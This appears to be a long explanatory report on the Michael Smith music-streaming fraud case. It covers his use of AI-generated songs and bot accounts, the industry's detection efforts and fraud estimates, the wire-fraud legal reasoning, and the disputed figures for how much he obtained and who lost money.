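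A single subscriber could not order that much, so these figures describe the supply of AI-generated music rather than what one fraudster could obtain. Venable says generative AI can now produce enormous quantities of plausible audio "at very low cost", but Smith already paid little for each song. A fraudster today would save more by not having to share the revenue. If Smith's June 2019 figures are right, his two partners were taking $22,000 of the $110,000 he made each month.

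The quality of AI-generated songs has also improved. In August 2020, Smith's supplier described generating vocals as a new ability. In October 2026, WFAE reported that some programs can easily be prompted to make realistic songs. AI-made artists have also reached the Billboard charts. A few successful songs are weak evidence of the average quality of millions, but a fraudster only needs songs that pass as ordinary music.

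A large catalogue is also easier to hide among other uploads now. By April 2026, the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, so someone uploading 10,000 songs a month would account for less than half a per cent of them. But Deezer can publish this figure only because it now looks for AI-generated music, which makes it harder to pass as a human musician than it was in 2019.

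*How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) links the supply of AI-generated songs to the growth of organised artificial streaming. A streaming farm also needs accounts, and a song generator does not help a fraudster pay for them, keep them open or make each one play enough to cover its cost.

Cheap generators may also make similar cases harder to prove. Much of the evidence about Smith's intentions comes from emails in which he asked his partners for more songs and explained why he needed them. Someone with a subscription to a song generator would not need to send such emails.

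## How the fraud was noticed and how common such fraud is

Starting in March 2018, music companies challenged Smith over artificial streams at least four times before his arrest. Each company could stop only the money it handled, and he kept collecting the rest.

### Six and a half years of warnings

This chronology comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, which quotes many of the emails. On 6 March 2018, the Manhattan distributor told Smith that one of his songs fit the usual criteria for abuse at "stores", the trade's word for streaming platforms. Smith denied planning any fraud and asked the company to release the song anyway. Whatever the company decided, he was still its customer seven months later.

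In October 2018 the same distributor wrote that several platforms had reported streaming abuse, and that it planned to remove all of Smith's releases everywhere. Smith called this "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal. Prosecutors do not say whether the distributor carried out its plan, but by March 2019 Smith was working with another distributor.

Also in October 2018, Smith tried out AI-generated songs and emailed his partners that each song should have only a few streams. The date of the distributor's message is not public, so it may have come after that email. Still, he learned from the notices that platforms could spot the streams of a small catalogue, and he then changed the catalogue's size.

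In March 2019, a streaming platform told Smith's new distributor that it believed he had committed streaming fraud. In his reply, Smith defended "my two albums", so the platform had probably caught the bots playing his own music. He also demanded to have his music and money back, which suggests that the platform had taken down the music and withheld payment. He had signed the contract for AI-generated songs only a month earlier, and by June he was reporting income of $110,000 a month.

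The indictment mentions no further challenge for four years. Then, in March and April 2023, the MLC stopped paying Smith's mechanical royalties and confronted him. It had noticed both the plays and how quickly he produced music. If he had 300,000 songs after five years, he would have had to write about 160 a day, or one every nine minutes around the clock. Invented artist names could not hide this output from the MLC, because it pays songwriters and publishers. Smith's representatives insisted that he was the human author of the works, which implies that he had registered them as his own compositions.

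After the guilty plea, the MLC told Music Business Worldwide that it had "identified the fraud early". It began paying royalties only in 2021 and identified the fraud about two years later, five years after the first distributor's notice.

| Date | Who acted | What happened | Income this could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Manhattan distributor | Queried one song | Recording royalties on that song |
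| October 2018 | The same distributor | Announced the removal of all his releases | Recording royalties on music it delivered |
| March 2019 | One streaming platform | Reported streaming fraud to another distributor | Royalties from that platform |
| March–April 2023 | The MLC | Halted payments | Mechanical royalties |
| September 2024 | Federal authorities | Arrested him | All of it |

Smith was arrested 17 months after the MLC's halt. Katherine Reilly, who headed the federal unit that charged him, described the investigation in the conference discussion published by Soni and colleagues. She, two other prosecutors and one FBI agent had to learn how royalties work and scroll through spreadsheets of streaming data, which she thinks nobody had collected on that scale before.

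### Why the payments continued

A distributor that drops a customer stops delivering that customer's music, but it cannot stop other distributors from delivering it. Smith used at least three distributors. On 3 March 2023, he promised the Florida distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. Two weeks later, one of his representatives wrote to the MLC demanding proof of manipulation.

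The MLC's halt on payments covered mechanical royalties but not performance or recording royalties. Smith's bots kept streaming, and in April 2023, while his representatives were still arguing with the MLC, they generated 80.9 million streams on YouTube Music family plans.

A platform can cut off both routes, but only for its own streams. According to Reilly, one platform removed Smith very quickly, and he "moved on to the next one", where he lasted much longer. She did not name either platform. The platform in the March 2019 episode may have been Spotify. At least one news outlet identified it from the wording of the terms quoted in the indictment.

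Spotify said that it had paid Smith only about $60,000 of the $10 million in the indictment, or 0.6 per cent, although it typically accounts for around half of all streams (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify*). A musician with an ordinary audience and the same total income would have received about $5 million from Spotify.

The $60,000 figure comes from Spotify. If it is right, Spotify limited its own losses very well. At the rates implied by Smith's emails, 0.3 to 0.5 cents per stream, $60,000 would pay for 12 to 20 million streams, which his bots could have produced in 18 to 30 days at their 2017 capacity. But the figure doesn't separate the streams Spotify rejected from the streams Smith never attempted there because he had moved his accounts elsewhere. Nearly all the money came from other services, so Spotify's success did little to reduce the fraud as a whole.

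The companies had no shared record of what each of them had found. Platforms compete with each other, as do distributors, and privacy rules and contracts restrict what they can say about a customer. Reilly also pointed out that the musicians who were losing money were the least able to notice. Each lost fractions of a cent, and none could see the platforms' data.

In 2023, several distributors and platforms founded the Music Fights Fraud Alliance to exchange information about suspected fraud. It works with the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, a nonprofit that already helped banks and the FBI share such information, and has built a system for pooling anonymised data. According to GEMA's *Music Fight Fraud Alliance Elects New Leaders and Welcomes 12 New Members*, the group has more than doubled since 2025 to over 35 organisations and now also covers fraud involving compositions.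 Fielding (2026) reports in *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures* that IFPI, the international record-industry body, is leading another effort that includes Universal and Sony.

Such a system might have stopped Smith in 2019, depending on what its members shared. A list of suspicious artists would have included the name on his two albums but not "Calm Baseball". A list of the people collecting the money would have been far more useful. Patra Sinner's company, the distributor Symphonic, pays an outside service to verify each customer's identity, and some customers never earn enough to cover the cost. Smith was a real person with a real musical career, so he could probably have passed an identity check. His distributor would have uncovered him through the check only if it could also find out that another company had already caught him.

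### What detection looks for

Fake accounts can show signs of fraud before they play any music. Ten thousand accounts on six-person family plans would make up nearly 1,700 invented households. Reilly suggests that platforms look more closely at a household if, for example, one member appears to be in the Philippines and another in Mexico. Smith ran all his accounts from his home, so without a disguise the households would all have appeared to be in one place. Prosecutors say he hid this with virtual private networks, services that make a computer appear to connect from somewhere else. To be convincing, he also had to make the members of each false family appear to be in the same place.

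Smith's debit cards were another clue. They were in different names, but many came from a single issuer of corporate cards, and the first digits of a card number identify its issuer. A platform that compared the cards used to pay for its family plans could therefore have found unusually many households using corporate cards from the same issuer. No public document shows whether any platform did this.

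Listening patterns are harder to disguise, because the fraud makes money only if the accounts play a great deal of music. A platform can also check which accounts play the same songs. An unknown musician's few listeners usually play plenty of famous music too, and their tastes in obscure music differ. Smith's catalogue had thousands of supposed artists, and almost all of their listeners must have been the same few thousand accounts, an overlap that adding more songs would not have removed.

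Fraudsters can make the overlap less obvious by having bots play popular songs as well, though those plays earn them nothing. Pye describes how they can also spread bots across many internet addresses and send the plays through playlists that look as if an editor chose the songs. According to Reilly, fraudsters now also divide their uploads among multiple identities, so one person looks like hundreds.

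The platforms reveal little about how they weigh these signs. One of Deezer's directors told McEvoy that the company has used AI since 2017 to look for suspicious content and fraudulent behaviour by users. According to AllHipHop's *Apple Music Raises Fraud Penalties After 2B Fake Streams* (2026), Apple Music checks every play and credits its low fraud rate to the security of Apple's devices and its use of human editors. Apple's *Measuring Impact* describes daily reports to its partners on flagged streams and content under review, and monthly reports on excluded streams. Apple also warns partners that music with manipulated streams on one platform may have them on others.

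Secrecy makes it harder for fraudsters to adapt, but it also leaves distributors with too little information to explain an accusation to a customer. Jon Glass, a lawyer at Warner Music, said platforms try to tell labels enough to reassure them without revealing their methods. Sinner said the limited data made it "very hard" to penalise a client.

### Detecting AI-generated audio

Detecting artificial streams requires examining accounts and plays, whereas AI-generated songs can be detected from their recordings before anyone has played them. Deezer (2026) says its software looks for small, usually inaudible traces that generative models leave in the sound. These traces differ between models, so the software can often identify which one made a song.

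Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human-made ones. To reduce errors, it labels albums rather than single tracks. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. The error rates probably also depend on which AI music generators are tested. Deezer can extend the detector to a new generator if it has examples of that generator's output, and says it has made progress in recognising music from generators the detector wasn't trained on.

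Deezer introduced this software in January 2025, four months after Smith's arrest. It is unclear how well a detector built around today's popular generators would recognise songs that a single company made with its own technology in 2019. Listeners would not have been much help either. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people, 97 per cent failed to tell AI-generated music from human-made music in a blind test of three songs.

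Older filters would not have caught the songs either. Glass said that platforms already search uploads for copies of existing recordings, including sped-up or pitch-shifted ones. Smith's songs were new recordings that he owned, so they did not match any existing recording.

Even a perfect AI detector could not have shown that Smith was committing fraud, because real people also play AI-generated songs. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Most listeners in the accompanying survey thought they had none. One track is a low threshold, and some people probably added theirs without knowing it was AI-generated, but they still chose to listen.

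Nor does human-made music rule out fraud. Deezer's figures make it possible to estimate how much fraud an AI detector would miss:

- AI-generated songs account for 1 to 3 per cent of all streams on Deezer.
- Up to 85 per cent of the streams on those songs were fraudulent in 2025.
- Fraudulent streams of AI-generated songs therefore make up at most about 0.9 to 2.6 per cent of all streams.
- Across the whole catalogue, 8 per cent of streams were fraudulent in 2025.

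Based on these numbers, AI-generated songs received at most a third of Deezer's fraudulent streams, and perhaps only a tenth. The rest went to songs that Deezer's software had not identified as AI-generated. This estimate is rough because it combines a share of listening from 2026 with fraud rates from 2025. Even so, a platform that looked for fraud only among AI-generated songs would miss most of it.

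Spotify's treatment of Boomy, a service for making songs with AI, shows how the two tasks can stay separate. In 2023, Spotify blocked certain Boomy tracks because it had detected artificial streaming of them. The block did not affect most of the millions of songs that people had made with Boomy.

### How a small error rate catches honest artists

Suppose a platform carries music by a million artists, and 1 per cent of them use bots. Its fraud detector catches 95 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest artists. It flags 9,500 cheats and 9,900 honest artists. A flagged artist is therefore slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the detector classifies about 99 per cent of artists correctly.

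This happens because honest artists vastly outnumber cheats, so a small percentage of them is still a large number of people. The result changes quickly with the number of cheats:

| Artists who use bots | Cheats flagged | Honest artists flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 8% | 76,000 | 9,200 | 11% |

The error rates in the example are invented. Deezer publishes error rates for its AI detector but no comparable ones for its detection of artificial streams, so outsiders can't calculate how many honest artists Deezer flags. A platform's share of fraudulent streams doesn't show what share of its artists cheat, because one person with thousands of accounts can produce millions of streams.

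Detecting AI-generated music reliably is easier, since about half of new uploads are now AI-generated. If Deezer receives 90,000 AI-generated tracks and 90,000 human-made ones in a day, its stated error rates imply that its detector misses about 180 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags at most 9 human-made ones, so almost every flag is correct. Nine wrong flags a day would still add up to nearly 3,300 a year, and running the same software over 100 million older human-made songs could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them.

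A platform can reduce false accusations by requiring stronger evidence, but then it catches fewer cheats. It can also add a second check. If that check wrongly confirms only 1 per cent of the 9,900 honest artists flagged in the first example, 99 remain accused. This improvement depends on errors in the two checks being unrelated. For example, a person who reviews the same graph that triggered the software may simply agree with the software.

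A marketing company inflated the plays of Sinner's former client without permission. More checking of the streams cannot help an artist in this position, because it would correctly show that the streams were artificial but not who ordered them. The platform would be right to withhold the royalties, but it should not treat the artist as a fraudster.

Sinner said that many unhappy clients object to such accusations and ask distributors for proof. Neither she nor the other speakers gave figures for how many of the objections were justified. Smith complained in 2019 that the platform had withheld his money, shown him no evidence and given him no chance to defend himself, much as an innocent musician might. A distributor would have needed to see the account data to know that he was lying. Platforms now charge distributors penalties for artificial streams, which gives distributors another reason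 to drop a customer rather than investigate.

### How common artificial streaming is

Estimates of artificial streaming range from less than 0.5 per cent to about 10 per cent of plays. The main figures measure different things and come from Apple, Deezer, the French public music agency Centre national de la musique, and Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
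| Apple | 2 billion, with a fraud rate under 0.5% | Streams that Apple Music rejected in 2025 |
| Deezer | 8% | Fraudulent share of all its streams in 2025 |
| Deezer | Up to 85% | Fraudulent share of its streams of AI-generated songs in 2025 |
| Deezer | Over 50% | AI-generated share of new uploads on peak days in June 2026 |
| Centre national de la musique | 1–3% | False plays detected in France in 2021 on three platforms |
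| Beatdapp | $2 billion a year | Estimated royalties lost worldwide |

In *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*, Ross (2026) uses a law firm's royalty calculator to estimate that the 2 billion streams Apple rejected would have earned about $17 million, or 0.85 cents a stream. Apple withheld the money, so the $17 million is what its detection saved other musicians rather than what they lost.

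A count of rejected streams leaves out any fraud that succeeds. Smith claimed over 4 billion streams across all platforms in about five years, or roughly 800 million a year. The streams that earned him royalties would not have appeared in a count like Apple's, because the platforms had accepted them. A low rate of rejected streams can mean that a platform has little fraud or that it misses a lot. Apple Music's vice president, Oliver Schusser, favours the first explanation and says free listening on other services is partly to blame for fraud. He may be right, since a fraudster who runs bots on free accounts has no subscription fees to earn back, but he is also promoting a service that charges everyone.

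Deezer's rate of 8 per cent is at least 16 times Apple's. Deezer may attract more fraud, detect more of it or define it more broadly, but the published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, so those streams should not be counted as losses.

The 85 per cent figure has received more attention, but it applies only to the small share of listening that goes to AI-generated songs. Deezer also raises the figure by keeping these songs out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, because fewer real people come across them while bots can still stream them. For example, suppose a song has 85 bot streams and 15 real ones. If recommendations had brought it another 85 real streams, the fraudulent share would have been 46 per cent with the same amount of fraud.

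Upload figures are even weaker evidence of fraud. Deezer received about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2025 and about 90,000 a day in June 2026. Many uploaders may hope for an audience and never find one. Deezer concludes that most such uploads are meant for fraud, but its evidence concerns streams, and a few catalogues played heavily by bots could account for most of those streams.

The Centre national de la musique's study, published in January 2023, is the closest of these to an outside count. It found that at least 1 to 3 per cent of plays in France in 2021, or 1 to 3 billion, were fake. It relied on what Spotify, Deezer and Qobuz had detected, so it too leaves out fraud that they missed. Amazon Music, Apple Music and YouTube Music did not supply data. These three paid Smith nearly all his money, if Spotify is right that it paid him $60,000.

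Beatdapp tries to include undetected fraud in its estimate. Soni and colleagues cite its figures of about 10 per cent of streams and $2 billion a year. The second figure is about a tenth of the recording industry's worldwide streaming revenue, which was $20.4 billion in 2024. But equating a tenth of streams with a tenth of revenue assumes that the platforms pay for every artificial stream. If they rejected four out of five, the loss would be about $400 million.

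Beatdapp's co-founder Morgan Hayduk gave McEvoy a lower figure of "a billion dollars minimum". He started from Deezer's finding that 18 per cent of uploads were AI-generated and said that this was roughly true across the industry. He valued each percentage point of market share at a couple of hundred million dollars, so a billion dollars would be about five points. The step from uploads to market share is weak, because AI-generated songs had only 1 to 3 per cent of Deezer's streams even after they had passed half of its uploads on peak days.

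Beatdapp benefits when the problem looks large, and The MLC is among the organisations that have announced they will use its services. Beatdapp may also have seen data from several companies that no single platform has. But it has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $2 billion is fraud it has observed and how much comes from multiplying a percentage by the industry's revenue.

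## Why the conduct was fraud and not only a breach of rules

The person behind artificial streams usually loses some royalties, and perhaps an account. After Smith's guilty plea, the trade publication CMU noted that the music industry had sued sellers of artificial streams in several countries, but that there had been few criminal cases against the fraudsters themselves. To convict Smith at trial, prosecutors would have had to prove that he lied to get money, not only that bots had played his songs.

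### The elements of wire fraud

Under the wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property, an intent to defraud, a false statement that matters, and the use of electronic communications.

A scheme does not have to succeed to be fraud. By October 2017, Smith had written out the arithmetic of his scheme, multiplying accounts by plays by royalties. The letters his representatives sent in 2023, pressing the MLC to release his royalties, furthered the scheme whether or not they brought in any money.

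Intent means aiming to deceive someone for gain. The evidence of it includes the false names, the disguised internet connections and Smith's instruction to his partners to "put every safety measure in to avoid detection", which the U.S. Department of Justice quotes in the indictment. A person who thinks something is allowed has little reason to hide it so carefully, although people also hide things that are merely against the rules.

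The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that wire fraud requires a "material" false statement, which usually means one that could influence the decision of whoever received it. The companies' behaviour shows that Smith's false statements met this test. When one platform suspected artificial streams, it withheld his money, and the MLC later did the same. They would hardly have paid him if he had told them the truth at the start.

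The object of the scheme must be money or property because the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let federal fraud law cover every kind of dishonesty. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), it rejected the theory that depriving someone of valuable information is enough. Smith sought money, so this element is simple in his case. A musician who used bots only to look popular, on a service that paid her nothing, would be a harder case.

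The use of wires is even easier to establish, because everything Smith did ran over the internet. He worked from his home in North Carolina, while one of his distributors and the company that issued his debit cards were in Manhattan. Prosecutors charged him with sending and receiving emails to and from the federal district that includes Manhattan, which allowed the court there to hear the case.

### Whom Smith deceived

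Smith lied most to the platforms, starting when he signed up. According to the indictment, he bought thousands of email accounts from bulk vendors, often in the names of people who did not exist, and registered subscriber accounts under those names. Each time, he also accepted terms that forbade manipulation. But the deception that earned him money was mostly conduct. The accounts looked as if people were choosing music on them, when code had already determined what they would play. The platforms then reported the false counts to the organisations that pay songwriters, so Smith could deceive those organisations without contacting them.

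In 2019 he also lied directly to a platform, telling it that he had "never done anything to artificially inflate my streams" and accusing it of slandering him to his distributors.

Prosecutors can point to what Smith told the distributors when they questioned him directly, so they don't have to infer deception from his conduct. In March 2018 he wrote to the Manhattan company, "We have no intentions of committing streaming fraud." That October he told it that there was no fraud "whatsoever", and five months later he assured another distributor that he had done "NOTHING" to inflate his streams. His promise to the Florida distributor in March 2023 was the last of these assurances. The denials earned no royalties by themselves, but Smith made them to keep the distributors he depended on.

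In the spring of 2023, Smith's representatives told the MLC that he had not manipulated any plays, that he had written the music himself, and that any promoters involved used only legitimate methods. The representatives may have believed this. One of them told the MLC, "I have asked Mike," and passed on his denial. Their belief would not protect Smith, because under section 2 of Title 18, which prosecutors cited in the wire fraud count, a person who deliberately causes someone else to commit a criminal act is as guilty as if he had done it himself.

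Smith gave the card company the names of dozens of invented employees, but he loaded the cards with his own funds, so he was apparently not trying to take the company's money. The lie helped him deceive the platforms by making each false household seem to pay from a separate source. Such a lie can be part of a fraud even if the person who is told it loses nothing.

As far as news reports show, Smith has admitted to lying only in general terms. At his sentencing he told the court, "I broke the law, I lied, I cut corners" (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). The individual emails remain the prosecutors' evidence, but they are quoted from documents and so are harder to dispute than a witness's memory.

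### AI-generated songs and the question of authorship

None of the charges treated generating, owning or uploading AI songs as a crime. Pulse Nigeria's *Man makes $8m using bots to stream his AI-generated music* (2026) is one of the few news reports to state this explicitly. Using invented artist names is not a crime in itself either, and musicians have long used stage names. Most of Smith's tools were also lawful, including the virtual private networks, rented computers and macros.

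If real people had listened to the songs, Smith would have been entitled to recording royalties. His right to mechanical royalties was more doubtful, because US copyright law protects "original works of authorship", and the Copyright Office and the courts take an author to be a human being. Under guidance on generative AI that the Office published on 16 March 2023, music has no human author if a person supplies only a prompt and the machine determines the expressive content, and the Office will not register it. A person who creatively arranges or alters the output can claim copyright in that contribution, but not in the rest. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington applied the same rule when it upheld the Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine.

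A mechanical royalty is the price of a copyright licence, so a composition without copyright earns no mechanical royalties. A pianist who records a Beethoven sonata can collect recording royalties, but nobody collects mechanical royalties on the composition, because it is in the public domain. A composition with no human author would also lack copyright, so the MLC would have had grounds to refuse payment on it even if every listener had been real.

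The claim of human authorship therefore supported Smith's right to the money. It also gave an innocent explanation for his catalogue by presenting him as a composer who worked unusually fast. On 23 March 2023, a week after the guidance appeared, one of his representatives told the MLC that none of his works were computer-generated and added, "Mike is the 'human' author!" On 27 April a representative wrote that they had "clearly demonstrated" this. The timing may be a coincidence, since the MLC was already questioning Smith by 17 March.

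Smith probably could not have honestly called himself the author, because his own creative contribution was mainly the titles and artist names, which copyright does not protect. If people at the AI company had composed parts of the songs, those parts might have had copyright, and the agreement would have passed it to Smith. He would then have owned the rights without being the author. No court has decided whether these songs had any copyright.

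Prosecutors accused Smith of lying as part of a scheme to inflate streaming data, and that accusation would stand even if he had written every song himself. His false claim of authorship was further evidence that he was willing to deceive the Mechanical Licensing Collective to get paid.

### The objection that he only broke contracts

Smith's guilty plea spared the court from ruling on whether conduct like his is a crime at all. There is a respectable argument that it should not be:

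1. Smith paid for the subscriptions on which his bots ran.
2. The plays took place. The platforms' software sent the songs, and the accounts played them for long enough to count.
3. The rule against bots came from terms of service, and breaking a contract is a matter for civil law.
4. The companies could therefore close his accounts, withhold his money or sue him, but the government had no business prosecuting him.

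Smith paid subscription fees, which bought access to music but no share of the royalty pool. He claimed that share separately, by passing off bots as listeners.

A stronger version of the point is that the platforms may not have lost money, which would make them unusual victims. A platform that pays out a fixed share of its revenue pays the same total no matter who receives it. In the earlier example of a $15 subscription, it also keeps $5 of the fee for each extra account, so it might have made slightly more money because of Smith's bots.

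The Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A contractor had won work painting a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia, partly by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. That business only passed paperwork along for a fee. The painting was satisfactory, so the contractor and its manager argued that the state had got what it paid for and lost nothing. Some appeals courts had accepted such arguments. The Court upheld the convictions, holding that somebody who uses a material lie to obtain money can commit wire fraud without intending to cause the victim a net economic loss.

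Under *Kousisis*, prosecutors would not have had to show that Amazon or Apple lost money. It was enough that Smith obtained their payments by a lie that mattered to them. His case is also easier than the contractor's. The contractor did paint the bridge, but nobody listened to Smith's songs, and other musicians lost money even if the platforms did not.

The claim that the plays took place is also true, in the sense that software played the recordings. Suppose a city pays its museums according to the number of visitors, and a museum director builds a machine to push the turnstile all night. The counter records every turn correctly, but the director still commits fraud by sending the city the total, because the city is paying for visitors and he knows there were none. Smith's stream counts were also accurate as counts of plays, but he gave each account an invented person's name, which encouraged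 the platforms to treat the plays as human listening.

The point about contracts has the most legal support. In 2009 a federal judge in Los Angeles threw out the conviction of Lori Drew, who had helped set up a false MySpace profile that was used to torment a teenage girl. Prosecutors had relied on a computer crime statute and the site's terms of service. The judge objected that treating any deliberate breach of those terms as a crime would make a great many ordinary users criminals. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers Manhattan overturned a penalty of more than $1.2 billion in a case about mortgages sold by the lender Countrywide. It held that even a deliberate breach of contract is not fraud unless the person intended to break the promise when making it.

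On the prosecutors' account, Smith's conduct was fraud by that distinction, because his bots were already running when he made his promise to the Florida distributor and the promise was therefore dishonest from the start. Drew's case also differs from his because prosecutors did not accuse her of using the false profile to obtain money. In addition, a federal regulation excludes manipulated plays from mechanical royalties, so for those royalties the rule against bots is not only contractual.

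Smith used false identities and flat denials to deceive the platforms, which made his conduct fraud as well as a breach of their terms. If he had opened a thousand accounts in his own name, told a platform that software would play his songs on them, and been paid anyway, he would have deceived nobody. If he had used his own name but kept quiet about the software, he would have broken the terms, and prosecutors would have had to argue that each play implied a listener to show deception. The terms of service were therefore only part of the evidence, showing that the platforms cared about bots and that Smith had reason to know it.

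The objection does reveal a weakness in one of the prosecutors' claims, that Smith's acceptance of the terms was a lie in its own right. If that were enough for fraud, it would also cover a subscriber who clicked "agree" while planning to share a family plan with a friend across town, since that too would be a false statement made to save money. The requirements of intent and materiality might exclude some such cases, but people would be relying on prosecutors not to pursue the rest. The case against Smith did not need so broad a theory.

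### From three counts to one

Each of the three original charges carried a maximum of 20 years in prison. Law360's *USA v. SMITH* lists the case under docket number 1:24-cr-00504.

| Charge | Statute | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud, as indicted | 18 U.S.C. § 1349 | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 18 U.S.C. § 1343 | 20 years |
| Conspiracy to launder money | 18 U.S.C. § 1956(h) | 20 years |
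| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud, as pleaded | Probably 18 U.S.C. § 371 | 5 years |

The laundering charge concerned the royalties that Smith allegedly loaded onto the debit cards. Prosecutors accused him of putting that money back into the fraud, not of spending it on luxuries.

Smith is the only defendant in the indictment, but some accounts are misleading about who was charged. *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes Smith "and his co-conspirators" as accused.

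Conspiracy is a separate crime from fraud because it consists of agreeing to commit fraud. Section 1349 requires proof that at least two people made such an agreement and that the defendant willfully joined it, according to the *Op4G plea agreement* (2025) from an unrelated federal case. Smith could therefore be guilty of conspiracy without proof that any particular email deceived anyone. The emails about needing "a TON of songs" are useful evidence of an agreement because he was writing to the people he allegedly agreed with.

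The offence he admitted has the same name as the first count of the indictment, but it cannot have been the same charge, because the maximum sentences differ. The first count was brought under section 1349, which gives a conspiracy the same maximum as the planned crime, normally 20 years for wire fraud. His plea carried a maximum of five years, which fits section 371, the general federal conspiracy statute. That section covers agreements to commit any federal offence and has a five-year maximum for felonies. News reports of the plea do not name the statute, so section 371 is an inference from the penalty, but a fairly safe one. Unlike section 1349, it also requires that one of the conspirators did something to carry out the agreement, which prosecutors could easily have shown from the billions of streams on record.

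The change capped Smith's sentence at five years. That limit is more usefully compared with the 20 years that a single count in the indictment would have allowed than with the combined 60 that Music Business Worldwide cites. A sentence near 60 years was never likely, because judges seldom stack maximum terms in a fraud case of this size. In return, the government got a conviction without a trial and Smith's agreement to the forfeiture.

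### When Smith knew it was wrong

At the plea hearing, Smith told the judge, "I knew that it was illegal to lie to get money," CMU reports. He did not say when he knew this, and the two sides disagreed about the timing before sentencing.

Smith's lawyers argued that he had not set out to commit a federal crime. According to an unsigned article on the website Yve Style, they told the court that he had believed his early activities were lawful and had consulted a well-known music attorney. They conceded that he later rationalised conduct he knew to be improper. Prosecutors replied that his words and actions showed he had understood the fraud from the outset. Cooke reports that one of them, Nicholas Chiuchiolo, told the judge that Smith "knew from the very beginning that what he was doing was wrong".

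The defence's account would not make Smith innocent even if it were true. Wire fraud requires an intent to deceive for gain, and a defendant can have that intent without knowing which statute forbids it. A lawyer's advice helps only if the client disclosed the relevant facts and then followed the advice. An attorney who heard only that a musician wanted to play his own songs on accounts he had paid for might have seen no crime, but would probably have answered differently after hearing about the invented families. Yve Style does not report what Smith asked or when.

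The dated evidence mostly supports the prosecutors. In May 2017, in the first year of the scheme, Smith told a helper by email to make up names and addresses. This shows that he meant to mislead the platforms, though he might still have thought he was breaking rules rather than committing a crime. By March 2018 that is hard to believe, because the Manhattan distributor had written to him about "streaming abuse" and Smith himself had used the word "fraud" in the exchange that prosecutors quote. Any innocent period must have ended by then, seven months before his bots played the first AI-generated song.

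## Who lost money and how much

Wire fraud does not require proof that anyone lost money, so Smith's guilty plea did not establish how much he took or from whom. Published totals range from about $8 million to more than $14 million.

### Four totals

Your EDM reports the highest figure, a prosecution estimate of everything Smith earned, including about $8 million he obtained by fraud. The lowest figure is the forfeiture, which *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (Curcio, 2026) describes as the amount prosecutors say he obtained through the scheme.

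| Amount | Where it comes from | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $14 million | Your EDM, citing prosecutors | Not stated | All his earnings |
| $12 million | Smith's email of February 2024 | Since 2019 | Royalties on his "existing music" |
| More than $10 million | Indictment | 2017–2024 | Royalties he allegedly obtained by fraud |
| $8,091,843.64 | Forfeiture order | 2017–2024 | Proceeds he must surrender |

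The figures may differ partly because they cover different periods. Smith's email leaves out the first two years of the scheme and most of its last year. In October 2017 he projected an income of $1.2 million a year, so the missing months could explain much of the difference between $12 million and $14 million.

The $6 million difference between Smith's total earnings and his fraudulent earnings is harder to explain. His email implies a rate of three-tenths of a cent per stream, so if all of that money were honest income, real people would have had to play his music about 2 billion times. That is hard to believe for a musician with a small catalogue and no large following. Prosecutors may have counted only the payments they could tie to bots, or accepted a lower figure in the plea negotiations.

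No one has publicly explained why the indictment's "more than $10 million" became $8.09 million. One possible explanation is that Smith's two partners were still receiving 10 per cent each, as they were in June 2019. He would then have kept 80 per cent, and $8,091,843.64 is 80 per cent of about $10.1 million. But the match may be a coincidence, because his contract with the AI company set a different share. Also, if the royalties reached Smith before he paid his partners, the government could have treated all of them as his proceeds.

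A defendant's gain can also differ from the victims' loss. In another royalty case, Jose Teran took royalties on about 50,000 song titles. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* puts the loss he caused at more than $23 million, but his own gain at just over $6 million. In Smith's case, any fees that distributors deducted before paying him would be part of the loss but not of his gain.

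### Whether the money came from other musicians

Jamie McDonald, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said Smith "robbed millions in royalty payments from genuine artists and their fans". Whether artists and fans lost that money depends on how the platforms calculate royalties.

The U.S. Department of Justice describes royalty pools that are generally a percentage of revenue. Extra plays do not increase revenue, so Smith's bots would have reduced other musicians' payments from those pools. TechRadar's *Man jailed after fraudulently making $8m from AI music using 1,000 bots* instead refers to the platforms' "per-stream payment plans", and Pulse Nigeria also says that they pay per stream. If the platforms paid a fixed price for each stream, the bots would have raised the platforms' bills and cost other musicians nothing.

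The pro-rata formula divides each royalty pool by streams, but Smith did not take equally from every pool. If Spotify is right that it paid him only about $60,000, a band whose listeners were all on Spotify lost almost nothing. The band would have lost more if those fans had used YouTube Music.

Smith's streams also took money from others only if they were counted and paid for, so his claim of 4 billion streams is a poor measure of the harm. The forfeiture figure is better, because a total that runs to the cent probably comes from payment records. The royalties that the MLC withheld in 2023 could still have left other songwriters short. If the MLC had already included Smith's plays when it divided the pool, they would have gone without his share until the MLC released it to them. The indictment does not include the amount withheld or what happened to it.

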